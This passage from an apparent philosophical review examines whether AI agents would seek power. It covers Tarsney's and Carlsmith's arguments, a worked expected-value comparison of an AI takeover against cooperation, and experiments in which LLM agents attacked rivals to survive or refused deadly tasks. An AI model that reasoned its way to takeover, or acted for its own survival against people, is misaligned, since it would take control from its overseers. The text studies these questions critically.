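The best response is that an agent with goals in the outside world could not achieve them from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contained. The agent would then have a reason to avoid shutdown again, but because of an assumption about its goals instead of the number of states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled rewards may not be realistic. A person deciding whether to help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favor a crime, but this hardly makes a crime likely. He expects capable systems to learn much about human values from training, and he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused a suggestion to give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research.

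A good answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do when it could act. Krakovna and Kramár also avoid part of the objection, because they consider only goals that fit the training record. They still need some assumption about which of those goals are likely, and Thorstad is right that they can't get one by counting possible goals.

### When power cannot be ranked

Tarsney defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. If an agent's goals are random and it breaks ties at random, it is more likely than not to prefer a position that gives it new lotteries and takes none away. If the range expands in every direction, as it might with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to prefer the new position.

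Most real choices add some possibilities and remove others, and then there may be no way to rank positions by power that holds for all goals. Tarsney proves this with two positions and four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

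| What the agent values | Ruling out one outcome | Favoring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please does better with the power to prevent its one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please does better with the power to promote its one good outcome. An observer who doesn't know which kind the agent is can't say which position is more powerful.

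The difficulty shrinks for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence would predict such an agent's behavior better than the behavior of an agent among many others of similar strength. In a world like today's, pursuing power is risky and rules out some attractive possibilities, such as a quiet private life.

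One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but who would each give way if anyone asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### When seeking power would be rational

In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith brings many of these doubts together in an account of when power-seeking would be rational. He groups the conditions under agency, motivation and incentives. The agent must be able to make plans and act on them, it must care about consequences that power would help it bring about, and seeking power must look better to it than its other options.

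Thorstad notes that AI systems may not be well described as pursuing goals. Tarsney and Levinstein and Rushing reply that developers have strong economic reasons to build systems that fit that description. Even a system with goals may have little motive to seek power, because many goals can be achieved too quickly for power to help. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, which gathering resources would delay. But developers also want systems that can carry out long projects, which leave more time for the benefits of gaining power early to outweigh the delay.

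An agent's incentive to attempt a takeover depends on how much it values the alternative. Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values cooperating with people at 80, attempting a takeover is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 80 percent. If it values cooperation at 20, a chance above 20 percent is enough.

Unpredictability can favor either choice. Suppose the agent comes to believe that people will keep a bargain only half the time, and that it gets nothing if they break it. The expected value of cooperating then falls from 80 to 40, so a takeover with a 50 percent chance of success becomes the better choice. But if people's unpredictability also lowers the takeover's chance of success to 30 percent, the agent should cooperate. Keeping promises to AI systems could therefore weaken their incentive to seek power, if they value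 what people promise.

### Language models in a world of scarce energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for such behavior in a simulation modeled on Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In their version, language models controlled the agents. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and died when they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

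To test how agents behave under extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. They tried eight models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With "You are a player in a simulation game" added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

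Masumori and Ikegami write that attack rates passed 80 percent in the strongest models, but only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so the results do not show that more capable models are generally more aggressive. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one when the researchers added the sentence about a game, a difference with a p-value of about 0.08. The effect of the wording is therefore uncertain, though large enough to raise doubts about a fixed survival instinct.

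In another test, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure and warned it that the route crossed poison that would soon kill it. Three models that had always complied when the route was safe complied only a third of the time. Three others still complied every time, but they advanced less than half as far as GPT-4o did on the safe route. This suggests that the poison usually killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that refused may have had no real chance of completing the task anyway.

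Agents came closest to stockpiling when energy was plentiful. Most agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units, but a substantial minority first built up much more. Extra energy had no drawback under the rules, unlike a bird's fat. In a different experiment with rich patches of energy, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini mostly stopped moving around once they had plenty.

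Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival-oriented reasoning from human writing. That explanation is plausible, but it differs from the one in Premise 3, because the models could have learned this reasoning without any training under unpredictable conditions.

The experiments also varied scarcity and danger rather than predictability. The starling experiments suggest a way to separate the effect of unpredictability from the effects of the other two. Agents could receive the same average amount of energy on a fixed schedule, at random times, or at random times with a reliable warning. If unpredictability itself leads to hoarding, agents that receive energy at random times without a warning should keep the largest reserves. Researchers could then penalize storage to see whether the agents stop accumulating once a larger reserve no longer improves their chances.
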